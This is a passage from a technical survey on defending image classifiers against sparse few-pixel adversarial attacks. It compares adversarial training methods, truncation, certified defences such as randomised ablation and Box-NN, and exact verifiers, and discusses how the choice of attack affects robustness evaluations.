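| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

A model trained on weak sparse attacks can do worse than one trained without any. At every budget in the table, the l1 and l2 models beat those trained with PGD₀. Zhong and Liu argue that l1 training succeeds because the l1 limit is the closest convex substitute for a limit on the number of pixels, and because l1 attacks tend to concentrate on relatively few pixels.

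The sTRADES model has about four points less clean accuracy than the ordinary model. The sAT results are less regular, with almost the same robust accuracy at 15 pixels as at 20, and Zhong and Liu say that sAT training is fairly unstable. When tested with Sparse-PGD alone, the 20-pixel sAT and sTRADES models appear to have robust accuracies of 75.3% and 81.7%, but these figures are too high because the models' gradients mislead the attack (gradient masking). *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* confirmed the masking in 2026 and found that the gradient on these models tends to rank candidate pixels in the wrong order.

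Results on other datasets follow the same pattern:

- On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, sTRADES reached 50.2% at 10 pixels. The best l1 model reached 18.5% and an ordinary model 0.1%.
- On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, sAT reached 61.2% at 200 pixels, compared with 1.8% for PGD₀ training and 0.0% for ordinary training.
- On German traffic signs (GTSRB), sAT reached 85.4% at 600 pixels, compared with 0.3% or less for the other two.

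The ImageNet-100 and traffic sign figures come from 500 test images each. On ImageNet-100, the sAT model even had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, 86.2% against 83.0%, but the difference is only 16 images.

The traffic sign result probably overstates the model's robustness. Zhong and Liu enlarged the signs to 224 by 224 pixels, so the 600 pixels made up 1.2% of each image. When Zhong and colleagues trained sAT on signs of 32 by 32 pixels and allowed 12 changed pixels, again 1.2%, robust accuracy was only 43.2%. They point out that Sparse-RS finds far more successful attacks when there are fewer pixels to search. The networks also differed, but the figure for the enlarged signs may be high partly because the attack stopped before finding pixel changes that would have worked.

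### Patches and other clustered changes

Zhong and Liu also tested attacks in which the altered pixels form patches or rows, like the marks left by a sticker or a strip of dirt. The table gives robust accuracy under versions of Sparse-AutoAttack adapted to these shapes.

| Data | Shape of the attack | Pixels changed, at most | Ordinary training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
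|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3 × 3 patches | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Two 10 × 10 patches | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | One row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |

Robustness to scattered pixels carries over only partly to patches. Zhong and Liu treat the patches as a type of attack not used in training, and conclude that adversarial training has an inherent weakness against such attacks.

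Two 3 by 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 pixels can use them. The robust accuracy of the sTRADES model at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, not 61.7%, provided that both tests used the same model, as the identical clean accuracy of 89.8% suggests. The correction is much larger on ImageNet-100, where two 10 by 10 patches fit exactly into the budget of 200 pixels and reduce sAT's robust accuracy from 61.2% to 10.0%. The standard attack misses these patches because it selects pixels one by one and seldom forms a solid block.

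The CIFAR-10 model had trained on attacks that changed up to 120 pixels, so the search could have produced a 5 by 5 patch, which has only 25, but it evidently rarely did. A defender who expects stickers should include patches in training. Training on more patches works better than training on larger ones. Against two 3 by 3 patches, the model trained on more patches reached 72.3%, and the model trained on larger ones reached 67.9%.

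Croce and Hein found a similar limit when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on changes that were hard to see. The attacker could change up to 100 pixels, but only in brightness and only where the image already varied. The network had a robust accuracy of 62.8% against these changes, compared with 34.6% for the network trained with PGD₀. But when the attacker could change 10 pixels to any colour, the network trained on hard-to-see changes had a robust accuracy of 5.6%.

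### Why one-step training collapses

Training with 20-step attacks took more than five hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor and at least 325 hours for ImageNet-100. When Zhong and colleagues used a single step to reduce training time, robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The failure of sAT is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. The one-step sAT model correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images attacked with one step, even though an attack should not make images easier to classify. The most likely explanation is that the attack depends on the true label, so the model learns to infer the label from the pixels the attack changed.

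Catastrophic overfitting also occurs in training against changes to every pixel, but for a different reason. Those models overfit to the size of the change, so a smaller change in the same direction fools them. Zhong and colleagues tested whether size was also the cause in sparse training by gradually fading in the one-step attacks. The model's accuracy never dropped below 69.1%, which ruled out size. The problem was the positions of the pixels chosen by the one-step attack, which were almost completely different from those chosen by Sparse-AutoAttack. Enlarging the training budget to 120 pixels, which greatly helps 20-step training, did not prevent the collapse. Robust accuracy stayed at zero, and clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

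A rough loss surface makes matters worse. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which works well if a small change in the weights changes that gradient only a little. Zhong and colleagues prove the following bound for two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂:

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B, where B = a · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4b

A, a and b are constants of the network, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the strongest attacks on the two sets of weights. The first term shrinks to zero as the weights approach each other, but B does not. A tiny change in the weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the best target, which makes the training gradient jump.

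These jumps can be especially large for sparse attacks. With a budget of 120 pixels, two attacks on the same image can differ by a total of 720, when each colour value ranges from 0 to 1. With the usual l∞ limit of 8 steps out of 255 they can differ by at most 193. (For the l2 limit, Zhong and colleagues give a maximum of 1, which is too low. A change spread evenly over the image can reach 55, but that does not affect the comparison.)

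The loss surface is rough even when the attacker may change only one pixel. Zhong and colleagues measured the average distance between the training gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks. It was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and less than 0.001 for l1, l2 and l∞ attacks. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because only the sparse model had undergone catastrophic overfitting.

The original sAT stops each attack as soon as the model misclassifies the image, which keeps the gradients moderate. Without this early stopping, even 20-step sAT overfitted at a training budget of 40 pixels and diverged at 120 pixels.

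### Fast-LS-l₀

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to smooth the loss. Their method, Fast-LS-l₀, combines one-step sTRADES with two additions:

- **Soft labels.** Halfway through training, the label of each image starts to follow the model's own predictions: new label = 0.9 · old label + 0.1 · prediction. If the label is 100% "cat" and the model predicts 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", the new label is 97% "cat" and 3% "dog".
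- **Random noise.** Before the attack, the trainer changes random pixels in the image, up to twice the training budget. This may compensate for poorly chosen positions, because the model sees changes in more places.

The sTRADES loss already has a clean part and an attacked part. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simpler mixed loss, (1 − α) · L(x) + α · L(x + δ), with α = 0.75. In their bound, this reduces B to 0.75a · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 3.5b, since the clean image does not depend on which pixels the attacker chooses. The table shows what each part contributes to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels.

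| Added to one-step training | sAT | Mixed loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |
| Random noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% |

Soft labels matter most, since they prevented catastrophic overfitting even in plain sAT, while a mixed loss alone did not. The labels have to follow the model's predictions. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, left robust accuracy at 0.0%. ATTA and GradAlign, two methods that prevent overfitting for other types of attack, also left it at 0.0%. With soft labels and noise added, ATTA reached 54.7% and GradAlign 34.4%.

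Fast-LS-l₀ performs nearly as well as 20-step training with a fraction of the computation. Soft labels and noise also improve the multi-step models, which use both in this comparison.

| Data and pixel budget | Fast-LS-l₀ | Training time | Best multi-step model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 63.0% | 50 min | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 52.2% | 1 h 5 min | 55.3% | 5 h 40 min |
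| Traffic signs (32 × 32), 12 pixels | 63.2% | 7 min | 77.6% | 1 h 2 min |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 72.4% | 43 h 48 min | 77.8% | 359 h 55 min |

On traffic signs the gap is still 14 points. A variant that also uses the divergence term to generate the attacks narrows it to 10 and takes two minutes longer. Since multi-step training on these small images takes only an hour, there is little reason to use a faster method.

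Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-l₀ classified 82.5% of clean images correctly and the best multi-step model 82.2%, compared with 89.8% for the original sTRADES. Switching from the original sTRADES to Fast-LS-l₀ therefore adds 1.3 points of robust accuracy but loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy. If attacks are rare, the original is the better model, and the only reason to switch is the shorter training time.

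The choice of network can matter more than the training method. A ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, reached 78.6% with Fast-LS-l₀, while the residual network of about the same size reached 63.0%. A Swin Transformer reached 58.9%, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too small for transformers without pretraining. In these results, ConvNeXt is the most promising starting point for anyone free to choose a model.

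Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other clustered shapes to future work. No one has yet run patch attacks on these models, so all the figures for Fast-LS-l₀ may be too high, as those for sAT and sTRADES were.

### Is adversarial training enough without truncation?

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) argues that adversarial training alone fails against sparse attacks and that the network itself has to change. A neuron in the first layer normally multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. With the paper's method, called truncation, the neuron discards the k largest and k smallest products and adds up the rest.

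Suppose a neuron has the products 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The ordinary sum is 0.9, and with k = 1 the truncated sum is 0.7. If an attacker changes the 0.1 to 50, the ordinary sum rises to 50.8, but the truncated sum rises only to 1.1 because the neuron discards the 50. Truncation adds little computation, and the truncated networks had nearly the same clean accuracy as the others.

Beliaev and colleagues trained networks with and without truncation on attacked images. The table shows robust accuracy after a Sparse-RS attack with 5,000 queries.

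| Data and network | Pixel budget | Adversarial training alone | With truncation (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8 | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 3 | 39.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 8 | 26.4% | 53.1% |

Truncation clearly helped in this experiment, but the attacker could set the altered pixels to values up to 100 times outside the normal range, which no image file or camera can produce. A single such value can outweigh all the other inputs to an ordinary neuron. When Beliaev and colleagues kept the pixels within the normal range and used a different attack, the median number of pixels needed to fool the untruncated MNIST network rose from 1 to 13, compared with 21 for the truncated network. On CIFAR-10, truncation still made a large difference within the normal range, with medians of 3 pixels for the untruncated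 network and 17 for the truncated one.

Their adversarial training was also weak by later standards, because they generated the attacked images with only 300 queries of Sparse-RS and renewed them only every few passes over the data. Zhong and Liu, who kept pixels within the normal range and generated new attacks for every batch, reached 71.6% at 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 with no truncation. The patch results suggest that the true figure is lower, but the defence still reached 46.7% even against two patches.

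Beliaev and colleagues prove that, for two classes with normally distributed data, truncated linear classifiers tolerate almost as many altered values as any classifier could, as the number of inputs grows. The proof covers changes of unlimited size. It shows that truncation is sufficient in this setting, but not that a deep network needs it when pixel values have fixed limits. Beliaev and colleagues describe their version of truncation for convolutional networks as a heuristic.

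Truncation may still be a useful addition to adversarial training. It limits the influence of extreme pixels, including those the training attack would have missed, where sAT and sTRADES are weak. A fair test would be to train a truncated network with Sparse-PGD, keep all pixels within the normal range, and include patches in the evaluation.

### Robustness to a single altered pixel

No published results for sAT, sTRADES or Fast-LS-l₀ use a budget of one pixel. A model's robust accuracy at one pixel must lie between its robust accuracy at 10 pixels and its clean accuracy. For sTRADES, the measured robust accuracy at 10 pixels is 71.6% and the clean accuracy is 89.8%. The 71.6% is an unreliable lower limit because a better attack would reduce it.

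Training against other kinds of attack gives mixed results. *DeepDefense* (2025) aligns the gradients in each layer of a network with the layer's features instead of training on sparse attacks. It compared several models and found them all similarly vulnerable to the one-pixel attack, probably because such regularisation mainly helps against attacks that follow the gradient. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two methods of training against small changes to the whole image at least halved the share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images.

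A defender can fill this gap with a reasonable amount of computation. The first phase of CornerSearch tries the eight extreme colours (every channel at 0 or 1) at every pixel, which takes 8,192 classifier runs for a CIFAR-10 image. All 10,000 test images take about 82 million runs, which is less computation than one 20-step training run. Because the search tries every pixel, it avoids the main weakness of the attacks used to train and test these models, which is choosing positions poorly, though it may still miss the right colour.

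## Proving that no few-pixel change alters the answer

A certificate proves that no change within a certified radius alters the model's answer for a given image, which a failed attack cannot prove, however thorough the search. The certificate covers every change within that radius, including patches like those that Zhong and Liu's standard attack missed on their adversarially trained models.

Developers can obtain certificates by building a classifier that makes the proof easy, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They can also keep an ordinary network and have a program check every possible few-pixel change to an image, but so far this works only for small networks.

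### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an image many times, each time from a small random selection of its pixels, and take a vote. An attacker who changes only a few pixels leaves most of these selections untouched. The method has three steps:

1. Keep k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and blank out the rest. (Here k counts the kept pixels, while r is the number of pixels the attacker changes.)
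2. Run the base classifier, a network trained on such incomplete images, and count its answer as one vote.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The class with the most votes is the final answer.

A blank pixel has to look different from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store each brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank pixel as (0, 0). A colour image then has six channels instead of three. Filling the blanks with the average colour worked almost as well.

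The proof compares a clean image with an attacked version that differs in r pixels. If a selection contains none of the r pixels, the two incomplete images are identical and the base classifier gives both the same vote. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(d, k) possible selections, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all the changed pixels. At worst, the attack changes every other vote, so the share of votes for any class can move by at most

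Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

There are ten ways to keep two of five pixels. Each pixel is kept in four of them, so altering one pixel can change at most 40% of the votes.

MNIST images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784, and Levine and Feizi's best setting was k = 45. One changed pixel appears in 45/784 of the selections and can move at most 5.7% of the votes. The chance that a selection misses eight changed pixels is

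739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622

so eight pixels can move at most about 38% of the votes.

A class that keeps more than half of the votes after the attack must win, so the certificate requires p − Δ > 0.5, where p is the leading class's share before the attack. This means p must exceed 55.7% for one pixel and 87.8% for eight. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels at this setting, because 12 pixels can change over half of the votes.

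Levine and Feizi also prove a condition that uses the runner-up's share: p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ. With 80% of the votes for the leading class and 3% for the runner-up, this condition certifies eight pixels, while the simpler one does not. They used the simpler condition in their experiments. The runner-up condition needs reliable limits on the shares of all classes at once, which can make those limits less precise when there are many classes.

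No computer can check every selection, so the system estimates p from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 selections to identify the leading class and another 10,000 to set a lower limit on p at 95% confidence. To certify eight pixels on MNIST, the leading class needs about 88.4% of the 10,000 votes, slightly more than the 87.8% the formula requires.

The guarantee is also useful once a system is running, when the operator sees only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. If the system certifies its answer for eight pixels, every image that differs from the received one in at most eight pixels gets the same answer. That includes the clean original if the attacker changed no more than eight pixels. An operator could accept certified answers and send the other images to a person.

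### How many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate, but each changed pixel then appears in more of the selections. The table shows the effect on the median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
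| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

The ImageNet medians are low mainly because the many images the classifier gets wrong count as failures. Among the images it classified correctly, the median radius was 63 pixels with 500 kept pixels, 33 with 1,000 and 16 with 2,000. The formula gives 69, 34 and 17 for a unanimous vote. The base classifier was therefore nearly unanimous on half of these images, and only a better bound or keeping fewer pixels could raise their certificates much.

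A defender concerned only with one-pixel attacks can keep far more pixels. If 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are kept, one changed pixel can change 25% of the votes, so the leading class needs just over 75%. Levine and Feizi kept at most 150 pixels on CIFAR-10. At that setting, the median radius of 4 implies that accuracy under any one-pixel attack is between 50% and the clean accuracy of 85.2%.

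Blanking pixels out works better than randomising them. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced pixels with random values and obtained a median radius of 4 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where they counted each colour channel separately. With random replacement, the base classifier has no information about which pixels are original. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for a one-pixel certificate on an ImageNet-sized image, a randomised copy retains about 51,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 116,000 for a blanked-out copy.

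### Tighter bounds and fixed groups of pixels

Later methods improved on these radii. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) compares several of them on MNIST. *Almost Tight l0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions* (Jia and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random selections but analyses the votes with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best possible statistical test. This raised the median radius from 8 to 10.

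Other researchers removed the randomness. They divide the pixels into fixed, non-overlapping groups, and the base classifier casts one vote per group, so a changed pixel can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. Suppose the leading class gets 45 of 60 votes and the runner-up gets 10. After 17 changed pixels the lead is still at least 1, so the certified radius is 17. The certificate holds with certainty, and the system needs 60 classifier runs instead of 11,000.

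*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that a deterministic version of the method does somewhat worse than the random one but runs much faster. It does worse partly because a unanimous vote certifies fewer pixels. Dividing an MNIST image into 17 groups gives each vote about 46 pixels, nearly the same as k = 45, but a unanimous vote then certifies 8 pixels, compared with 11 for random selections.

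*Feature Partition Aggregation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) nevertheless did slightly better than randomised ablation. Its groups consist of evenly spaced pixels, so each group sparsely covers the whole image. The median radius on MNIST was 9 with a plain majority vote and 12 with an added run-off. Fixed groups may be easier to learn from because the same positions always appear together.

### Box-NN

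Pal and colleagues' own classifier, Box-NN, stores a large number of "boxes", each with a class label, and returns the label of the box nearest to the image instead of taking a vote. Each box gives a permitted brightness range for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted range.

A pixel outside its range adds 1 to the distance however extreme its colour is, so an attacker gains nothing from very strong changes. Changing one pixel alters the distance to any box by at most 1. If the nearest box is at distance d₁ and the nearest box with a different label is at distance d₂, the prediction is safe as long as

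r < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

For example, if the nearest box is labeled "7" and is 20 pixels away, and the nearest box with another label is 47 pixels away, the certified radius is 13 pixels.

Training starts with boxes around randomly chosen training images, extending 0.1 above and below each pixel's brightness. Gradient descent then adjusts the boxes' limits. The number of pixels outside their ranges has no useful gradient, so during training Pal and colleagues replace it with the amount by which each pixel lies outside its range.

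The table gives the median certified radius of each method at its best setting, with the clean accuracy in brackets where the studies give a number for it. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Method | Certainty | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised ablation | 95% | 8 (96.7%) | 16 | 7 (78.3%) | 16 (61.0%) |
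| Tighter bound (Jia and colleagues) | 95% | 10 | – | – | – |
| Fixed groups, majority vote | 100% | 9 | – | – | – |
| Fixed groups, run-off | 100% | 12 | – | – | – |
| Box-NN | 100% | 13 | 22 | – | – |

Box-NN has the largest medians, but Pal and colleagues' plots show that some settings of the older methods certify more images at small radii, including a radius of zero, where this means higher clean accuracy. A defender who expects one to three changed pixels should therefore compare the methods at those radii instead of by their medians. Box-NN is also unproven on colour photographs. Pal and colleagues say its main limitation is the difficulty of learning good boxes for more complicated datasets.

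Pal and colleagues motivate the design of Box-NN with a theorem. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must concentrate in a region that occupies at most a fraction C · exp(−r²/n) of the space of all possible images, where r is the radius, n is the number of pixels and C is at least 1. For MNIST and a radius of 13, the exponential factor is 0.81. A class that fills four fifths of the space could satisfy this condition, so the theorem hardly restricts anything at realistic radii, and the case for Box-NN depends on its measured results.

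### Checking an ordinary network

All these methods require a special classifier. A verifier instead takes a trained network and one image and tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the answer.

Proving this for one-pixel changes is manageable because an MNIST image has only 784 positions to check. At each position, the verifier lets the pixel take any brightness from 0 to 1 and keeps all the others fixed. GPUPoly, a fast verification program, then calculates lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the right class's lead over every other class is positive, no brightness at that position can change the answer. When the bounds are too loose to decide, a slower, exact method called mixed-integer programming settles the case.

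The number of position sets grows very quickly with the budget. The times below assume 16 milliseconds per set. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports this measurement for GPUPoly on a small MNIST network with 34 free pixels.

| Pixels changed | Position sets in an MNIST image | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
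| 1 | 784 | 13 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 82 minutes |
| 3 | 80 million | 15 days |
| 4 | 16 billion | 8 years |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 years |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 160,000 years |

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report exact results for one-pixel attacks on the first 100 test images of each dataset. A small convolutional network classified 70 of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and no one-pixel change could alter its answer on 61 of those. Five MNIST networks each classified 94 to 99 images correctly, and the same was true for 93 to 97 of those.

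#### Covering designs

For larger budgets, the verifier needs a shortcut. If the answer stays the same however 34 particular pixels change, it also stays the same when only four or five of them change, so one check can replace thousands. The verifier therefore needs a list of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of r pixels lies inside at least one block. Such a list is called a covering design.

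If an image has seven pixels, A to G, and an attacker can change up to two, the blocks ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF contain all 21 possible pairs, so checking these seven blocks is enough.

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, was the first to use this idea. It checks each block with GPUPoly and splits the blocks that fail into smaller ones. If a block of only r pixels still fails, Calzone uses mixed-integer programming to settle the case. Fewer blocks are needed when they are larger, but larger blocks fail more often, so Calzone begins by testing random blocks of every size and uses their success rates and running times to plan the run.

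Most of Calzone's time goes into the first covering, and for five pixels its coverings were on average 8.4 times as large as the theoretical minimum. CoVerD, the successor by Shapira and colleagues, uses much smaller coverings from projective geometry. These exist only for certain numbers of pixels, not including 784, so CoVerD takes a covering for a larger number and deletes the surplus pixels from every block. The blocks then differ in size, but they still cover every choice of r pixels.

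Shapira and colleagues describe a run on one MNIST image with a budget of four pixels. GPUPoly verified 94% of the sampled 34-pixel blocks and 66% of the 41-pixel blocks. A covering with an average block size of 41 would need 137,561 blocks, compared with 292,561 for an average size of 34, but more of the larger blocks would fail and have to be split. Allowing for this, CoVerD estimated 28 minutes for the larger blocks and 21 for the smaller ones. It used the smaller blocks and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. The run took 659,326 checks, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and never needed the exact method.

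On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It proved some MNIST images robust to six changed pixels in under 42 minutes. Colour images are much harder to verify. Proving a CIFAR-10 image robust to only three changed pixels took an average of 5.8 million fast checks and 1,900 exact ones.

#### Bounds that respect the budget

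CoVerD's checks are stricter than necessary because they let all 34 pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this excess strictness with convex-hull bounds, which add up only the r most extreme contributions.

They illustrate the gain with a neuron that computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ from three inputs between −1 and 1. For the image (−0.3, 0, 0.65), its value is 3.95. Changing only the first, second or third input can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively. The lower bound is therefore −12 if all three inputs may change, but −10.6 if only two may. In their small example network, tighter bounds like this raised the lower bound of the output from −1 to 0.05. The proof required an output of at least 0, so it succeeded only with the new bounds.

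The new bounds are still too loose to handle a whole image in one step. Without a covering design, they verified none of the robust Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, even for a single changed pixel. Inside CoVerD, however, they allow larger blocks. On each network's hardest robust images, they made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Some easier images took longer, but only where both versions finished within minutes.

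#### FocusBranch

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends these bounds to a more flexible way of dividing up the problem. In CoVerD, a block must contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch can also examine cases where only some of the changed pixels lie in a chosen set and the rest may be anywhere.

Suppose the budget is five pixels. FocusBranch can check whether the answer stays the same when pixels 10 and 20 change together with any three others. If the bounds prove that it does, this one check covers 79 million sets of positions. There are only 306,936 pairs of pixels, so if every pair passes, the image needs 306,936 checks instead of 2.4 trillion. When a pair fails, FocusBranch adds a third pixel and checks again. Before it starts, it samples different kinds of cases to predict whether this approach or a covering design will be faster for the image.

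Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 100 images for each of 11 small networks, nine trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST. They first ran the σ-zero attack and set aside the images on which it succeeded. Each verifier then had 30 minutes per image. The table gives totals for all 1,100 cases.

| Pixel budget | Correctly classified, no successful attack known | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with convex-hull bounds |
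|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

Together, the attack and the proofs bound the true robust accuracy. For three pixels it is exactly 940 out of 1,100, or 85.5%, because the verifier proved the classifier robust on every image where the attack failed. For five pixels it lies between 58% and 67%, and for six between 33% and 59%.

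Part of the improvement comes from engineering. FocusBranch checks many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, which its competitor cannot do, and this accounts for much of its advantage on convolutional networks. Without the new bounds, CoVerD proved only 100 of the 740 images robust to five-pixel changes, although it was designed for runs of up to five hours.

The networks in these tests are tiny by current standards, most having between 384 and 4,852 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested the largest, with 34,688 neurons, on ten images, with a budget of three pixels and a limit of one hour. FocusBranch proved robustness for eight of the nine images that remained after the attack. They also tested only ten images on the CIFAR-10 network, which classified nine correctly. Known attacks of up to three pixels succeeded on four of these, and FocusBranch proved robustness for four of the other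 five. None of these experiments involved a ResNet, a vision transformer or images of ImageNet size.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its radius. A 5 by 5 sticker changes 25 pixels, more than any median in the comparison above, and a slight change in lighting alters every pixel. A defender who expects such changes needs a different kind of guarantee.

An image without a certificate may still be safe. Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, a black-box method, and needed a median of 31 changed pixels to succeed, although the median certified radius was 8. The true median for the fewest pixels that can change the answer lies between the two. The certificate is conservative because it counts every selection containing a changed pixel as a vote for the attacker's class, although one changed pixel among 45 often doesn't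 affect the vote.

Certificates from sampled votes can also be wrong. At 95% confidence, the method may overestimate the leading class's share for up to 5% of images, although this matters only when the share is close to the threshold. When Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications at 99.9% confidence with 100,000 selections per image, the medians did not change. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible selections, but the running system uses a sample, so it sometimes has to abstain when two classes are close. At the best settings, this happened for less than 1% of the clean images.

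Exact verifiers avoid sampling errors in the proof, but they are too slow to check images as they arrive, so a developer has to generalise from test images to future ones. If 72 of 100 test images are proved robust, the share for similar new images could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. The guarantee also depends on the software. For example, Deng and colleagues' proof that FocusBranch is correct assumes that the mixed-integer solver makes no mistakes.

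Classifiers that make proofs easy are also less accurate on clean images. With the settings that gave the largest median radius, randomised ablation reduced clean accuracy from 93.0% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 61.0% on ImageNet. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because on CIFAR-10 with 75 kept pixels the base classifier had memorised the training set, even though it probably never saw the same selection of pixels twice. It classified 99.3% of the incomplete training images correctly but only 74.1% of the incomplete test images. A larger network, ResNet-50, raised accuracy on the incomplete test images to 75.2%, but Levine and Feizi did not use it for certification because running it 10,000 times per image would have taken too much computation.

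## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most defences against sparse attacks have no certificate, so their developers can only show that certain attacks failed. This evidence is only as strong as the attacks tested. A fair test applies several strong attacks to the complete system, including any repair step or detector, because a real attacker may know how the system works.

### How much the choice of attack matters

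Zhong and Liu ran the same set of attacks on many CIFAR-10 models, allowing each attack to change up to 20 pixels per image. The table shows the robust accuracy of three 18-layer residual networks, each trained on a different kind of attack: PGD₀, Sparse-PGD (sAT), or attacks that limit the sum of all changes (l1). The last column gives the running time for 1,000 images on one graphics processor, measured on a fourth model, sTRADES.

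| Attack | Access | PGD₀-trained | sAT | l1-trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | White-box | 62.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% | 92 min |
| PGD₀ | White-box | 56.0% | 78.0% | 39.8% | 750 min |
| SAIF | White-box | 47.9% | 76.6% | 55.6% | 122 min |
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 16.5% | 52.1% | 32.3% | 604 min |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | White-box | 21.6% | 75.3% | 18.8% | 45 min |
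| Sparse-PGD, exact gradient | White-box | 9.9% | 75.9% | 17.9% | 42 min |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box | 2.9% | 36.2% | 25.0% | 59 min |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | Both | 2.4% | 36.2% | 16.9% | 148 min |

The PGD₀-trained model scores 56.0% under PGD₀ but 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Too little computation for PGD₀ does not explain the gap, because Zhong and Liu ran it in ten versions with 300 steps and five restarts each, up to 15,000 steps per image, and it was the slowest attack of all. The sAT model scores at least 75.3% against every white-box attack, but 36.2% once the black-box attack Sparse-RS is added to the test.

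Croce and Hein attacked a public MNIST network that had been trained against small changes to every pixel. When the attacks could change up to 15 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool, 60.0% under PGD₀ and 0.0% under CornerSearch. A developer who tested it only with SparseFool would have wrongly reported near-perfect robustness.

Even a good attack can fail with the wrong settings. Zhong and Liu tested a sTRADES model against a single 5 by 5 patch, using Sparse-PGD with different step sizes for the colours. The model scored 58.1% with a step of a quarter of the colour range, which works best for scattered pixels, but only 26.7% with a step 20 times smaller.

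### Gradient masking

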